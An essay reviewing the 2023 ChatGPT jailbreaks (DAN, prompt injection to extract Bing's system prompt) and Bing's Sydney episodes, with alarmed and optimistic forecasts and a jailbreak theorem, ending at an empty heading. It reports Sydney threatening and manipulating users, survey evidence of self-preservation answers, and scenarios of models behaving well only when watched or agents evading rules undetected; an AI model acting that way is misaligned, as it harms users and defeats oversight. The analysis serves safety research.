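# How the 2023 evidence from jailbreaks and Bing's Sydney held up through 2026

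## What happened in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. The two products introduced the general public to conversation with large language models. Both failed publicly almost immediately. ChatGPT's users found prompts that made it break its rules. Bing's chatbot, codenamed Sydney internally, insulted and threatened people in some conversations and declared its love to a newspaper columnist. Researchers have argued ever since about whether these failures showed that developers cannot control such models, or only that they had built the early ones badly.

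### How a chatbot is made

A language model starts out as a program that predicts text. In the main training run, its developer gives it a huge amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the *token* (a word or piece of a word) that came next. Nothing in this procedure rewards truth or politeness. The resulting *base model* will continue a news report, a physics lecture or a forum argument, depending on which the text so far resembles. In *Bing*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) explained that a search engine built on such a model makes things up and states them with great confidence, because the model completes sentences in a statistically likely way.

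Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by training it further. The easier method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample conversations where the assistant behaves well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes more work. People compare the model's answers and pick the better ones, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. Unlike imitation, which only shows the model good conversations, RLHF also penalizes bad answers that the model itself produced. *Safety training* is the part of this further training that teaches a model what to refuse and how to behave.

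The *system prompt* contains the developer's standing instructions. The software places it before the user's first message, and the user normally doesn't see it. The models of 2022 and 2023 processed it like any other text in the conversation, so later text could weaken its effect. The system prompt helps shape the model's *persona*, the character it consistently presents. ChatGPT's persona was a polite and rather bland assistant, unlike Sydney's.

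### Jailbreaks

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. People found jailbreaks for ChatGPT on the day it was released. The best-known early example is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a block of text that Reddit users began sharing in December 2022. When pasted into ChatGPT, it often made the model reply as a character who ignored OpenAI's rules. Using it was free and took no technical knowledge, and once one person had found a working version, anyone could copy it.

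In *AI #1*, published in February 2023, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described a cycle in which people worked hard to get offensive statements out of ChatGPT, OpenAI quickly blocked that style of request, and users came back with new versions. He noted that this made jailbreaking harder over time and the rules more restrictive for everyone.

A *universal jailbreak* is a single method that unlocks most or all requests in a forbidden field. It is stronger than a jailbreak that gets one bad answer from a chatbot, because the user doesn't have to start again for the next question. DAN was meant to be universal, but its results varied from one attempt to the next. During 2023, several research papers presented ways to automate the search for jailbreaks, so that a computer could generate and test candidates instead of a person.

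### Sydney

Microsoft had used the name Sydney for years. Fortune (2023) quoted a company spokesperson who called it an old codename for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that Microsoft began testing in India in late 2020. Semafor published a similar statement, in which Microsoft added that what it learned from those tests had informed its work on the new Bing.

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in those tests posting as Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot was being rude, and pasted in its replies. One was "You are irrelevant and doomed". In another, which Willison (2023) quoted in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, the chatbot rejected the user's feedback because "I am perfect and superior". The forum has since gone offline, but an archived copy of the thread survives. Fortune could not authenticate the replies, but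 noted that they resembled what other people were getting by February 2023.

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and let people in from a waiting list. Willison recounts that in the launch demonstration, the chatbot made up many of the figures in a summary of the clothing company Gap's accounts. By 10 February, according to the timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024), the technology site Ars Technica was reporting that users had extracted the system prompt. They did this by *prompt injection*, a term Willison coined in September 2022 for giving a model instructions that override its developer's.

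Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, was one of the people who extracted a list of rules for "Sydney", and he posted it on Twitter. Under these rules, the chatbot must not disclose the name "Sydney", and its responses should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". If a user asks for the rules or tries to change them, it must decline because they are "confidential and permanent". Willison thought the text was roughly genuine, since several people had obtained nearly the same text in different ways. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive who oversaw Bing, objected that the real prompt would also have included worked examples, so the leak was at best incomplete.

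Bing's misbehaviour began to surface in the same days. On 12 February a Reddit user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, and Bing answered that it had not come out yet because the year was 2022. The user was not attacking the system, but when he corrected the date, Bing suggested that his phone might have a virus, accused him of wasting its time, and told him, "You have not been a good user." It then offered him a button to apologise.

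Von Hagen later asked Bing what it knew about him, and whether protecting its rules from him was more important than not harming him. The chatbot searched the web for his name and found his tweets about the leaked document. It called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety" and said, "My rules are more important than not harming you". It added that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first", and that it would report him to the authorities if he hacked it again.

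Von Hagen's question had already set the chatbot's rules against his safety, so the chatbot did not introduce that comparison. Much of the reply is also a garbled version of the system prompt. The leaked rules tell Sydney what to do when a user requests harmful content (add a disclaimer, summarise search results harmlessly, or do a similar but harmless task), and the threat is followed immediately by the same list of options, including a promise not to write jokes for politicians. That makes the threat look less like a plan, but it was still a hostile message to a named customer from a product that, according to its own rules, could act only within the chat box.

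Other users got worse responses from Bing. In a long conversation with an Associated Press reporter, it compared the reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

On 16 February, Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* published his account of a two-hour session, along with the transcript. thezvi goes through it stage by stage. Roose started with the chatbot's name and rules, then asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden side of a personality. The chatbot listed destructive acts, including hacking computers and spreading misinformation, before a stock apology replaced the list. A filter had evidently caught the text, but only after Roose had read it. He rephrased the question and got a list anyway. When he asked further questions, the chatbot brought up stolen nuclear codes and people killing one another, until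 the filter deleted that as well.

The chatbot then turned hostile and asked Roose to end the conversation. He switched to friendlier questions. When he asked for the names of junior employees on the project, it gave Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee, which resemble the placeholder names in cryptography textbooks. Later he asked for a secret, and it replied that Sydney loved him. When Roose said he was married, the chatbot insisted that he was not in love with his spouse and kept returning to the subject until he ended the session. Mollman (2023) reported that the session left Roose "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened".

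Roose largely prompted the violent fantasies himself. He asked what a dark side would want, and a text predictor gave a fitting answer. The invented employees are a reason not to treat anything in the transcript as a report of facts inside Microsoft. The declaration of love is harder to attribute to Roose's questions, because he did not ask for it and tried to change the subject afterward.

Microsoft responded by capping chats at five messages per conversation and fifty per day. In its review of the first week, it said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about what it was answering, and that the model tended to pick up the user's tone. Parakhin called the cap "not the best way—just the fastest". It made the strangest exchanges much less likely, but also made the product worse for anyone with a long research question. Microsoft later loosened the cap gradually, as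 Jacob Roach noted in Digital Trends.

It is unclear how common such episodes were. Parakhin said most sessions lasted one to three turns, and the screenshots that spread were the ones people thought worth posting.

### What caused it

Microsoft released the chatbot about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. In March 2023 it confirmed that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4, the then-unreleased successor to the model behind ChatGPT. So Sydney was more capable than ChatGPT but behaved much worse, and that combination needed explaining.

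Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, offered the most influential explanation within days, in a forum comment that thezvi reprinted. Sydney, he proposed, was "a GPT-4 model developed in a hurry" that had never gone through RLHF. His argument went roughly like this:

- OpenAI and Microsoft shared as little as they could, so Microsoft probably received a bare model without OpenAI's store of human ratings.
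- Building an RLHF process from scratch in the time available was close to impossible, while fine-tuning on sample dialogues is quick and low-risk. An engineer with a hard deadline would choose fine-tuning.
- A model that has only imitated good conversations has no practice in recovering from bad ones. Once an exchange goes off course, each odd reply becomes part of the text that the model continues, and the errors build up. ChatGPT tended to snap back to its usual manner. Sydney got steadily stranger.
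- Bing could search the web. As articles about Sydney's outbursts appeared, it could retrieve them and take them as a description of how Sydney talks.

It's a good argument because it explains the repetitive sentences typical of a base model, the decline over long chats, and the contrast with ChatGPT. Willison had suspected something similar from the leaked prompt, which looked to him like an attempt to do with written instructions what OpenAI had done with RLHF. But neither man had inside knowledge of how Sydney was built.

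Branwen later wrote that events had confirmed his theory, and they did confirm the part about GPT-4. His claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF is less certain. He pointed out that Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering, had described the safety work at length at the launch and mentioned fine-tuning and automated testing, but never RLHF. He also cited Parakhin's remark on 1 March that a new version used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", which might mean that the old version had not. But a *New Yorker* article of late 2023, written with the help of Microsoft sources, described hundreds of workers rating paired answers from Microsoft's version of GPT-4, a process called RLHF. Branwen admitted that he could not reconcile this with his theory. He guessed that the ratings came after the February trouble, or that Microsoft had done RLHF so badly that nobody noticed.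 Either is possible, and nothing quoted here from Microsoft settles the question.

The evidence that Microsoft had been warned is stronger. The *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move more slowly and had said it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. Roach thought the reported warnings "held water" because the limits on replies followed so soon. This supports the view that the product was rushed, but it doesn't show which step of the training Microsoft left out.

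Parakhin's explanations have shifted in emphasis. In 2023 he described a fault in long conversations, where the model lost track of who had said what and, when somebody was arguing, continued the argument. He said the whole line of attack was a surprise, since Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". In April 2026 he told the podcast Latent Space that Sydney's character was deliberate and that his team had put a lot of effort into shaping it. He had learned from Alice, a voice assistant he had worked on at the Russian company Yandex, that a chatbot which is polite but a little on edge "draws people in".

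Both accounts can be true. A team might aim for a slightly edgy manner, test it mostly in short exchanges, and discover only after launch that a two-hour conversation could end in threats. Still, the later account is one man's recollection after three years, and it conveniently presents an embarrassment as a design choice that went a bit too far.

The record of Microsoft's tests in India is incomplete. Parakhin told Latent Space that the first Sydney there contained no OpenAI model and ran on Turing Megatron, which Microsoft had built with the chip company Nvidia. He recalled that users of that version were already complaining that the chatbot was gaslighting them. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 on Bing in India at some point. According to the Indian outlet Madhyamam, which summarised a later *New Yorker* investigation, it did so against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the two companies'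 joint safety board. Microsoft first denied that the tests had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that they had after the investigation came out.

It is unclear which model told a user in November 2022 that she was irrelevant and doomed. If it was GPT-4, Branwen's explanation covers her case too. If it was Turing Megatron, two quite different models behaved the same way under the same name, and a more likely cause than the missing RLHF is something they shared, such as Microsoft's dialogue data or the personality that Parakhin's team had given them.

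## The alarmed reading and what it forecast

Some people took the DAN prompts and Sydney's threats as early signs of a serious problem, that developers could not reliably control their models. They argued that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to make their chatbots behave and failed, and that neither company had a better method ready for the more powerful systems to come. This is the *alarmed reading* of the 2023 evidence. Its main defenders held it for quite different reasons and expected different things to happen next.

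### Scott Alexander on the limits of RLHF

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, argued in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, that "the world's leading AI companies cannot control their AIs". He reasoned that OpenAI badly wanted a chatbot that journalists couldn't trick into saying something racist. It had put very capable people on the problem, and they had used RLHF, the best technique they knew, but users still got around the training. Alexander also thought ChatGPT had disproved the old reassurance that an AI only does what its programmers tell it to, because nobody at OpenAI had programmed it to hand out drug recipes.

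Alexander cared little about offensive chatbots as such. He worried because the people building them admitted to him that they had no better technique waiting for the AIs of ten years later, which might be much smarter and run vital infrastructure. OpenAI conceded something similar in public. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that holds the alarmed view, quotes Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, who wrote in 2023 that they had no solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. Nobody had built such a machine, so to argue from ChatGPT to superintelligence, Alexander needed reasons to think that more work wouldn't simply fix the failures of 2022.

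One was that such training takes so many examples. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, had tried to train a story-writing model to leave out violence whatever the prompt. By its account, it had to find and penalize about 6,000 bad responses to halve the rate of failures, and people could still get the model to write violence with clever prompts. Alexander wrote that another 6,000 might halve the rate again, but that the rate might never reach zero.

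Those numbers are less discouraging than they look. If each halving really took 6,000 examples, about 80,000 examples would cut the failure rate ten-thousandfold, and OpenAI had a huge number of users finding examples for free. Alexander was still right that the rate wouldn't reach zero. Even a failure rate of one in a million means a hundred failures in a hundred million conversations, and people looking for failures will find them more often than that because they don't choose conversations at random.

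He also thought that training could keep replacing one fault with another. Human raters want answers that are helpful, true and inoffensive, but sometimes no answer is all three. A model penalized for being unhelpful may start inventing things, and if it is then penalized for that, it may start giving offence.

Alexander's last reason was that RLHF can only penalize bad answers that come up while people are checking. A model that understood this could behave well during training and differently afterwards. He thought ChatGPT was far from intelligent enough to do this, but no number of patched jailbreaks would rule it out in a smarter model. He also didn't expect greater intelligence to solve the problem by making models understand what their developers meant, because ChatGPT could already explain its rules very well and then break them. However, he had heard rumours that more capable models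 in development did a little better, and he left the possibility open.

Still, he expected OpenAI to recover from its embarrassment. He guessed that within months or years chatbots might be about as secure as ordinary software, which "Mossad and a few obsessives can break" while other people use it as its makers intended. Jailbreaks that take a lot of effort would therefore not prove him wrong, because he predicted them. In his view the strategy stops working only when a single failure would be disastrous or a model behaves differently when nobody is checking.

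### Evan Hubinger's "scary hypothesis"

Alexander was writing about a chatbot that mostly behaved well until someone tricked it. Two months later, Sydney became hostile to a user who had only asked about a film. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected eleven examples of Sydney's behaviour in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023) and called them "definitely worse than the ChatGPT jailbreaks" he had seen.

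He was most surprised by how badly the companies had fine-tuned the model, and he didn't know why. One possibility, which he called "the scary hypothesis", was that Bing ran on a larger or newer model than ChatGPT did, and that failures in which a chatbot seems to pursue aims of its own are harder to remove from larger models. Microsoft's confirmation that Bing used GPT-4 supported the first half, while the second half was a guess that he presented as such. In the comments on the post, he agreed that many other explanations were plausible, including that Microsoft had deliberately trained a different character. Parakhin said something close to this in 2026.

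Hubinger had some evidence for his guess. He co-wrote *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic that tested models of different sizes with batches of questions. Before any RLHF, the largest models chose answers expressing a wish for self-preservation about 60% of the time, while smaller ones stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. Some unwanted answers also became more common with more RLHF.

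This is weak support for the hypothesis. A gap of ten percentage points on a questionnaire is very different from threatening a customer, and the models were playing an assistant character when they answered. The RLHF result matters more than the size result because the training strengthened the behaviour instead of removing it.

Readers also objected that a program can print a threat without containing anything like a plan to carry it out. Hubinger replied that by "misaligned" he meant only that the chatbot was doing what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably did not want. That claim is modest and hard to deny, but it can be true even if nothing alarming caused the behavior.

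Branwen's theory that Microsoft had skipped RLHF was a more serious problem for the hypothesis, because if Sydney was never trained with RLHF, its behaviour can't show that RLHF fails on larger models. One reader took comfort in this, but Branwen told him not to.

### Gwern Branwen's two forecasts

Branwen answered that the hacks of ChatGPT, which had certainly gone through RLHF, had already demonstrated the problem. He worried that AI developers were repeating the history of C, the programming language behind much of the world's basic software. C doesn't stop a program from writing data past the end of the memory reserved for it, and an attacker can use such an overrun to take over the program. Engineers knew about this type of flaw in the 1960s, *Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit* made it famous in 1996, and people were still finding new cases in 2023. Branwen mimicked the C programmers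 who replied that they could patch each example, that everyone just had to be careful with memory, and that fixing the problem surely wouldn't take three decades.

The language's design keeps producing holes, so patching them one at a time never ends. In a chatbot, the corresponding flaw would be that instructions and information arrive in the same stream of text. Branwen compared a retrieved web page to unsigned code from a stranger, which the model runs with full privileges.

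Taken literally, this forecast runs into the 2050s, so a few years of evidence can count against it but can't confirm it. It also allows for a lot of progress. People still find memory bugs in C programs, but breaking into a well-maintained one is now work for specialists, and billions of people use such programs every day. If jailbreaks follow the same path, they will be left mostly to people like those in Alexander's forecast, Mossad and a few obsessives.

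Branwen also made an odder forecast, that future models would absorb accounts of Sydney's outbursts in training. Bing could already retrieve those accounts from the web. Microsoft could tame the current model and delete every mention of Sydney from its own data, he wrote, but to some degree it was already too late. He argued that a later model would need little text to pick up the character, because a character that had emerged once by accident can't have been very improbable.

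He made this more specific in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024). By then, people had reported Sydney-like behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft's Copilot. He found the most striking samples in the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which had no safety training to hide the character. He expected Sydney to be stronger in Llama 4 because that model would also learn from images, and much of the original text survives only in screenshots. In the leading commercial chatbots, he expected the character to be present but hard to bring out. He thought users might have to prompt a chatbot so much that everyone would say they had created the character themselves.

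That last part makes the forecast hard to disprove, because Branwen is right if Sydney appears easily and can still claim to be right if it appears only after elaborate prompting. Llama 4 is a fairer test because he named it in advance. A commenter on *the void*, an essay about the character of AI assistants, made a reasonable counterargument that training text about AIs does shape the base model, but later training overwhelms the effect. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) reports that the transcripts did at least get into the training data of later models.

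Branwen also responded to people who found Sydney funny, arguing that an AI too weak to do harm looks ridiculous when it threatens someone. People laugh, the company patches the behaviour, and when nothing terrible follows, they conclude that there was never any danger. He thought Microsoft's patches had fixed nothing fundamental. Investigations of real disasters do tend to find near misses that people had dismissed. But plenty of odd incidents lead nowhere, and the argument fits them just as well, so it doesn't help determine which kind Sydney was.

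### Nicholas Carlini's warning from image recognition

Branwen drew a comparison with ordinary software. Nicholas Carlini, then a security researcher at Google DeepMind, drew a closer one in a 2024 talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He described what happened when his field tried to defend image classifiers, the programs that identify what is in a picture.

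About ten years earlier, researchers had discovered that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier give almost any answer. Carlini showed a photograph that a leading classifier labelled a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a change too small for people to notice, the same classifier labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence. That mistake was harmless, but the fault turned up in machine learning models generally, and researchers wrote over nine thousand papers on it.

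Researchers had achieved surprisingly little for their effort. Carlini examined a defence published that year at a top computer security conference. In its developers' own test, the classifier became more accurate under attack, and they should have realised from this that the test was broken. He changed one character of the code, and accuracy fell from 92% without an attack to 5% under one. The best work in the field was much better, but results on a standard set of images, which had improved steadily up to 2020, had barely moved in the four years since.

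Carlini thought defences for language models would be harder to test than defences for image models. People agree on the correct answer for a picture, and a computer can search automatically for changes to the picture that make the model answer wrongly. He could tell within two days whether an image defence worked. For a chatbot, nobody can write a formula that separates all dangerous answers from harmless ones, and automatic search works poorly on text. He didn't think anyone knew how to check a language model defence in the same way, and he feared that many papers would claim robustness that no one could verify.

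He was talking to people who worried about AI systems going wrong by themselves, so he explained why attackers should interest them. If somebody who is trying hard can't make a model do something, the model won't do it by accident either. This is a good reason to test with attackers, but a model that fails under attack may never fail without one.

Carlini conceded two weak points in the comparison. First, image researchers may have set themselves too hard a problem by assuming an attacker who had complete access to the model and could alter any pixel at will. A ChatGPT user has no such access. Second, when asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, he agreed that it might be a lot easier, because an attacker can continuously adjust about a million numbers in a picture, but a prompt has only perhaps a thousand words from a fixed vocabulary. He objected, however, that nobody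 would be able to tell whether the defenders had succeeded.

The argument has since hardened. *Position* (2025), a paper subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", warned that another decade of such work might also fail to produce meaningful progress. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) agreed about the past, when researchers broke more than 50 published defences, but argued that language models were unlikely to repeat the pattern. Attacking a large model takes so much computing that many researchers won't have the means or the incentive to check other people's defences, so a bad defence could go unexposed.

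FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, had made the general point in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many safety researchers had assumed that more capable systems would naturally become harder to attack, but game-playing programs far stronger than any human had turned out to be highly vulnerable. FAR.AI therefore raised the possibility that worst-case performance would keep lagging behind average-case performance, however capable the systems became.

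### A theorem about prompts

These arguments all rest on experience, which can change. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) offered a mathematical proof instead.

They assume that every sentence has a score for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's score is the average over the sentences it would produce. They then describe the model as a mixture of two parts:

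$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $P_-$ is an ill-behaved part, $P_+$ is a well-behaved part, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small. The model continues a text as if one of two authors, one nasty and one nice, had written all of it, weighting each by how likely they are to be the author.

A prompt then works as evidence about the author. If a sentence is more typical of the nasty author, it raises the odds that the rest of the text is his as well:

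$$\text{new odds} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(\text{prompt})}{P_+(\text{prompt})}$$

Suppose that $\alpha$, the initial weight of the model's ill-behaved part, is one in a million, and that each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds in that part's favour by $e$, about 2.72. After 7 sentences the odds are about 1 to 900. After 14 they are slightly better than even, because $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million. After 20 they are nearly 500 to 1. Each time better training makes the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only 7 more sentences to reach even odds.

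In the general version each sentence multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ measures how easy it is to tell the two parts apart. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt brings the model's score to within $\epsilon$ of a bad level $\gamma$, the ceiling on the ill-behaved part's own score, and that the prompt needs no more than this many sentences:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

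With the numbers above and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that comes to about 18.

They extended the proof to some common precautions. If a system prompt tells the model to behave, the attacker needs additional text in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's polite refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. This fits Branwen's account of Sydney rather well, since once a chatbot's own replies turn nasty, they count as evidence for the badly behaved part.

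Wolf and colleagues also tried it on a real model, Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved part of a model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used its text as the prompt. About three sentences were enough because $\beta$ was large, even though their estimates of $\alpha$ ranged from roughly one in 66 million down to one in 10 trillion. $\beta$ was also about five times larger in the model with RLHF than in the one without, which led them to conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to reach with a prompt. They left the conjecture as an open question. In the worked example, a thousandfold drop in $\alpha$ together with a rise in $\beta$ from 1 to 5 would reduce the number of sentences the attacker needs from 14 to just over 4. The behaviours they tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are quite different from giving out weapon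 recipes.

The proof divides a model's output into a worse part and a better part, which is always possible on paper. It then makes the much stronger assumption that the worse part stays bad whatever the prompt, and that the two parts never start to sound alike, however long the text gets. It also assumes that the model isn't trained further during the attack and that the worse part has some weight to start with. The guarantee covers only the next sentence the model produces, so extending it to a long set of instructions would need a separate argument.

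The theorem shows that a long enough prompt can, at most, make the whole model behave like its ill-behaved part. If that part gives a forbidden answer 30% of the time, the prompt can raise the chance of that answer only to about 30%. People often take the theorem to prove more than this. In a 2026 forum thread under *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, one commenter cited it as solid mathematical proof that nobody can fix jailbreaking, because a long enough prompt brings any possible behaviour arbitrarily close to certainty. The commenter then reread the paper and retracted the claim about certainty.

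Another commenter unfairly called the proof silly, but also made the best point in the thread, which is that the existence of a bad input doesn't make defence hopeless. The right password will open any encrypted file, yet the file is safe because finding the password takes too much computation. The theorem limits how long the attacker's prompt has to be, but not how much work it takes to find one. The Llama experiment suggests that finding one isn't always hard.

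The theorem also applies only to a model on its own, not to one behind a separate filter that can block its answers. The nearest case that Wolf and colleagues covered is a system that writes several answers and shows the user the best one. This adds little protection, since at $\beta = 1$ the attacker needs only about 7 more sentences when the system chooses the best of a thousand answers. But that system always shows an answer, which a filter doesn't have to do. Filters also make mistakes, and attackers may well learn to exploit them, but the proof doesn't show that they will succeed. Wolf and colleagues themselves recommended methods that control a model while it is running. Later theory hasn't extended the result to filtered models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), for instance, is about the trade-off between reward and drift from the base model.

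### The forecasts

Several of these were warnings or possibilities when their authors wrote them, and they are worded here so that events can count against them.

- Branwen expected people to go on finding new jailbreaks for decades, however many the developers patched.
- Alexander thought jailbreaking might soon become too hard for nearly everyone except state agencies and a few obsessives.
- He also expected that a sufficiently clever model could behave well under observation and badly otherwise.
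- Hubinger suggested that failures like Sydney's might be harder to remove from larger and more capable models.
- Branwen predicted that Sydney's character would resurface in models trained on its transcripts, and more strongly in Llama 4 than before.
- Carlini feared that researchers would publish defences for language models that nobody could verify, and have little to show for it after ten years.
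- FAR.AI thought that resistance to attack might keep lagging behind capability.
- If Wolf and colleagues are right, safety training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it will leave the model open to fairly short prompts, unless something outside the model stops them.

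## The optimistic reading and what it forecast

Other researchers looked at the same jailbreaks and hostile chatbot and thought that language models were, if anything, unusually easy to control. The best-known defenders of this *optimistic reading* in 2023 were the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* quotes Pope on his efforts, with some others, to bring into public debate the view that AI won't doom humanity. In September 2023 he won the $50,000 first prize in an essay contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, for a critique of a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes more powerful and abandons human values.

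In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a reply to a pessimist's podcast interview, Pope wrote that ChatGPT behaves as OpenAI intended in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but "quickly fails against a clever prompter". He therefore agreed with Scott Alexander about what had happened but disagreed about what it was evidence of.

### Controlling people and controlling AIs

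In another 2023 essay, on AI and the centralisation of power, Pope sorted methods of control into three groups and argued that each works better on an AI than on a person.

He called the first one prompting, which he defined broadly as influencing what someone perceives in order to influence what they do, including through offers, threats and emotional appeals. An AI's developer controls everything the AI perceives and can lie to it without consequences. The developer can also try many prompts without the AI knowing about the others, and can often use the model's internal numbers to work out which prompt will sway it most.

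The second is training. Parents and schools can change only a small part of what a child experiences and have to hope the child learns the right lesson. A developer picks all the data, decides which actions to reward, and can then test the resulting model in millions of situations.

The third is direct interference with thought. People rarely do this to each other beyond getting somebody drunk to make them more agreeable. AI researchers routinely do it to AIs, which have no legal right to stop them.

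Pope expected the gap to widen because AIs make good research subjects. A researcher can restore a model to exactly its earlier state after each experiment, which nobody can do with a person. A company that spent $50 million to control an AI perfectly could also copy the result as often as it liked, whereas spending that much to control one human would be a waste.

Most of this is hard to dispute for the chatbots of 2023. But only the developer can train a model or interfere with it directly, while anyone with an account can write a prompt. If prompts influence AIs much more than they influence people, strangers can use that influence too. A bank clerk, by contrast, wouldn't open the vault because a customer handed over a paragraph about a character who ignores the bank's rules.

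Pope worried about who would be in charge of controllable AI. He feared that governments and rich companies could turn money directly into loyal intelligence, and he thought GPT-4 was already good enough to search people's messages for forbidden opinions.

### Jailbreaks as a form of control

Pope considered jailbreaks as a possible counterargument to his essay. OpenAI uses RLHF to try to get a model that never insults people, and a user who wants insults writes a prompt to get them. Pope counted both as control techniques. "The models are being controlled, just by different people at different times," he wrote. By then, the DAN prompt had reached version 11. Pope did not think this back and forth showed that AIs are inherently hard to control. He compared that conclusion to watching a ping-pong match and deciding that the balls naturally turn round after somebody hits them.

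Belrose and Pope repeated the argument more bluntly in their November 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They said it made no sense to cite jailbreaks as evidence that AIs are difficult to control, "because jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method".

In a comment on Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), AI safety researcher Sam Marks replied that he didn't really understand this. He wrote that the developer had wanted a model that would never say anything racist, whatever anyone typed. Since a little pressure could make it do so, he argued, the developer had failed at alignment, even if the attacker had succeeded at it. He suspected that the failure came partly from habits left over from the main training run, such as continuing a text in whatever way would look plausible on the web. He considered removing those habits part of the developer's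 job.

The two sides were using "control" differently. A successful jailbreak proves that the model is controllable in the sense that somebody can steer it, but it also proves that the company can't decide what the model will do for strangers. Alexander's claim was about companies, so Marks's objection holds against the ping-pong comparison. The comparison does work against the belief that a jailbroken chatbot has escaped everyone's control and is following some purpose of its own.

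Pope also offered a rule of thumb that the technique applied most recently typically determines how a model behaves. This favours the user, who always writes the prompt after the developer has finished training. It also suggests that a developer who wants final control needs something that acts after the prompt, such as a filter on the model's answers.

Another commenter, Noosphere89, defended Belrose and Pope on different grounds, arguing that a person, not the AI, carries out the jailbreak. The discussion that followed raised two possible exceptions. A model might learn to fool the second model that scores its answers during training, and an AI agent might persuade other models to break their rules because that helped with its task. But the participants wanted people to separate misuse from misalignment much more carefully, since the two need different solutions. A company can deal with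 misuse by blocking requests or closing accounts, but those measures won't help much if the model starts breaking rules without being asked. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* challenged that separation in 2026.

One pessimist fully conceded the point about jailbreaks, saying that people worried about extinction didn't argue from them. Alexander had argued from jailbreaks a year earlier, but most of the worry was indeed about AIs much smarter than ChatGPT.

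### Does a good AI have to resist every attack?

Pope had given a fuller version of the Noosphere89 defence earlier in 2023, in his reply to the podcast. He objected to treating alignment as a branch of computer security. A security product that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. The training algorithm doesn't adapt to defeat a method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time, so Pope thought such a method would be very close to a full solution.

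He accepted that a released product does have opponents among its users. But he wrote that "ChatGPT isn't trying to jailbreak itself" and that it doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards situations where it could break OpenAI's rules.

Pope added that people aren't perfectly robust either. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion would make anyone behave badly, however moral they were, but nobody concludes that all humans have bad values. He thought the important question was whether a person or an AI seeks out or avoids such situations. People try to avoid being tortured, and an AI that knows it is vulnerable and doesn't want to be attacked successfully will also take steps to protect itself. He thought such an AI would be much easier to build than one that no attack could break.

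This is a sensible standard for values, but a poor one for a public chatbot. Pope's example was a moral human who gives way under torture, but users could jailbreak ChatGPT with a block of text from Reddit. His evidence that ChatGPT and GPT-4 already preferred not to be jailbroken was their own answers when he asked them. OpenAI had trained them to give agreeable answers to questions like that, and Pope acknowledged that they couldn't yet make themselves more resistant.

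A reader raised a better objection, based on agents. If an AI pursues a goal over a long period and its rules forbid some effective ways of reaching it, the AI has a reason to get around the rules, and in that sense to jailbreak itself. Developers will patch the cases they notice, which favours agents that evade the rules undetected. ChatGPT had no long-running tasks of this kind in early 2023, so its good behaviour in ordinary chats couldn't settle whether agents would do this.

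### Sydney as a case of skipped training

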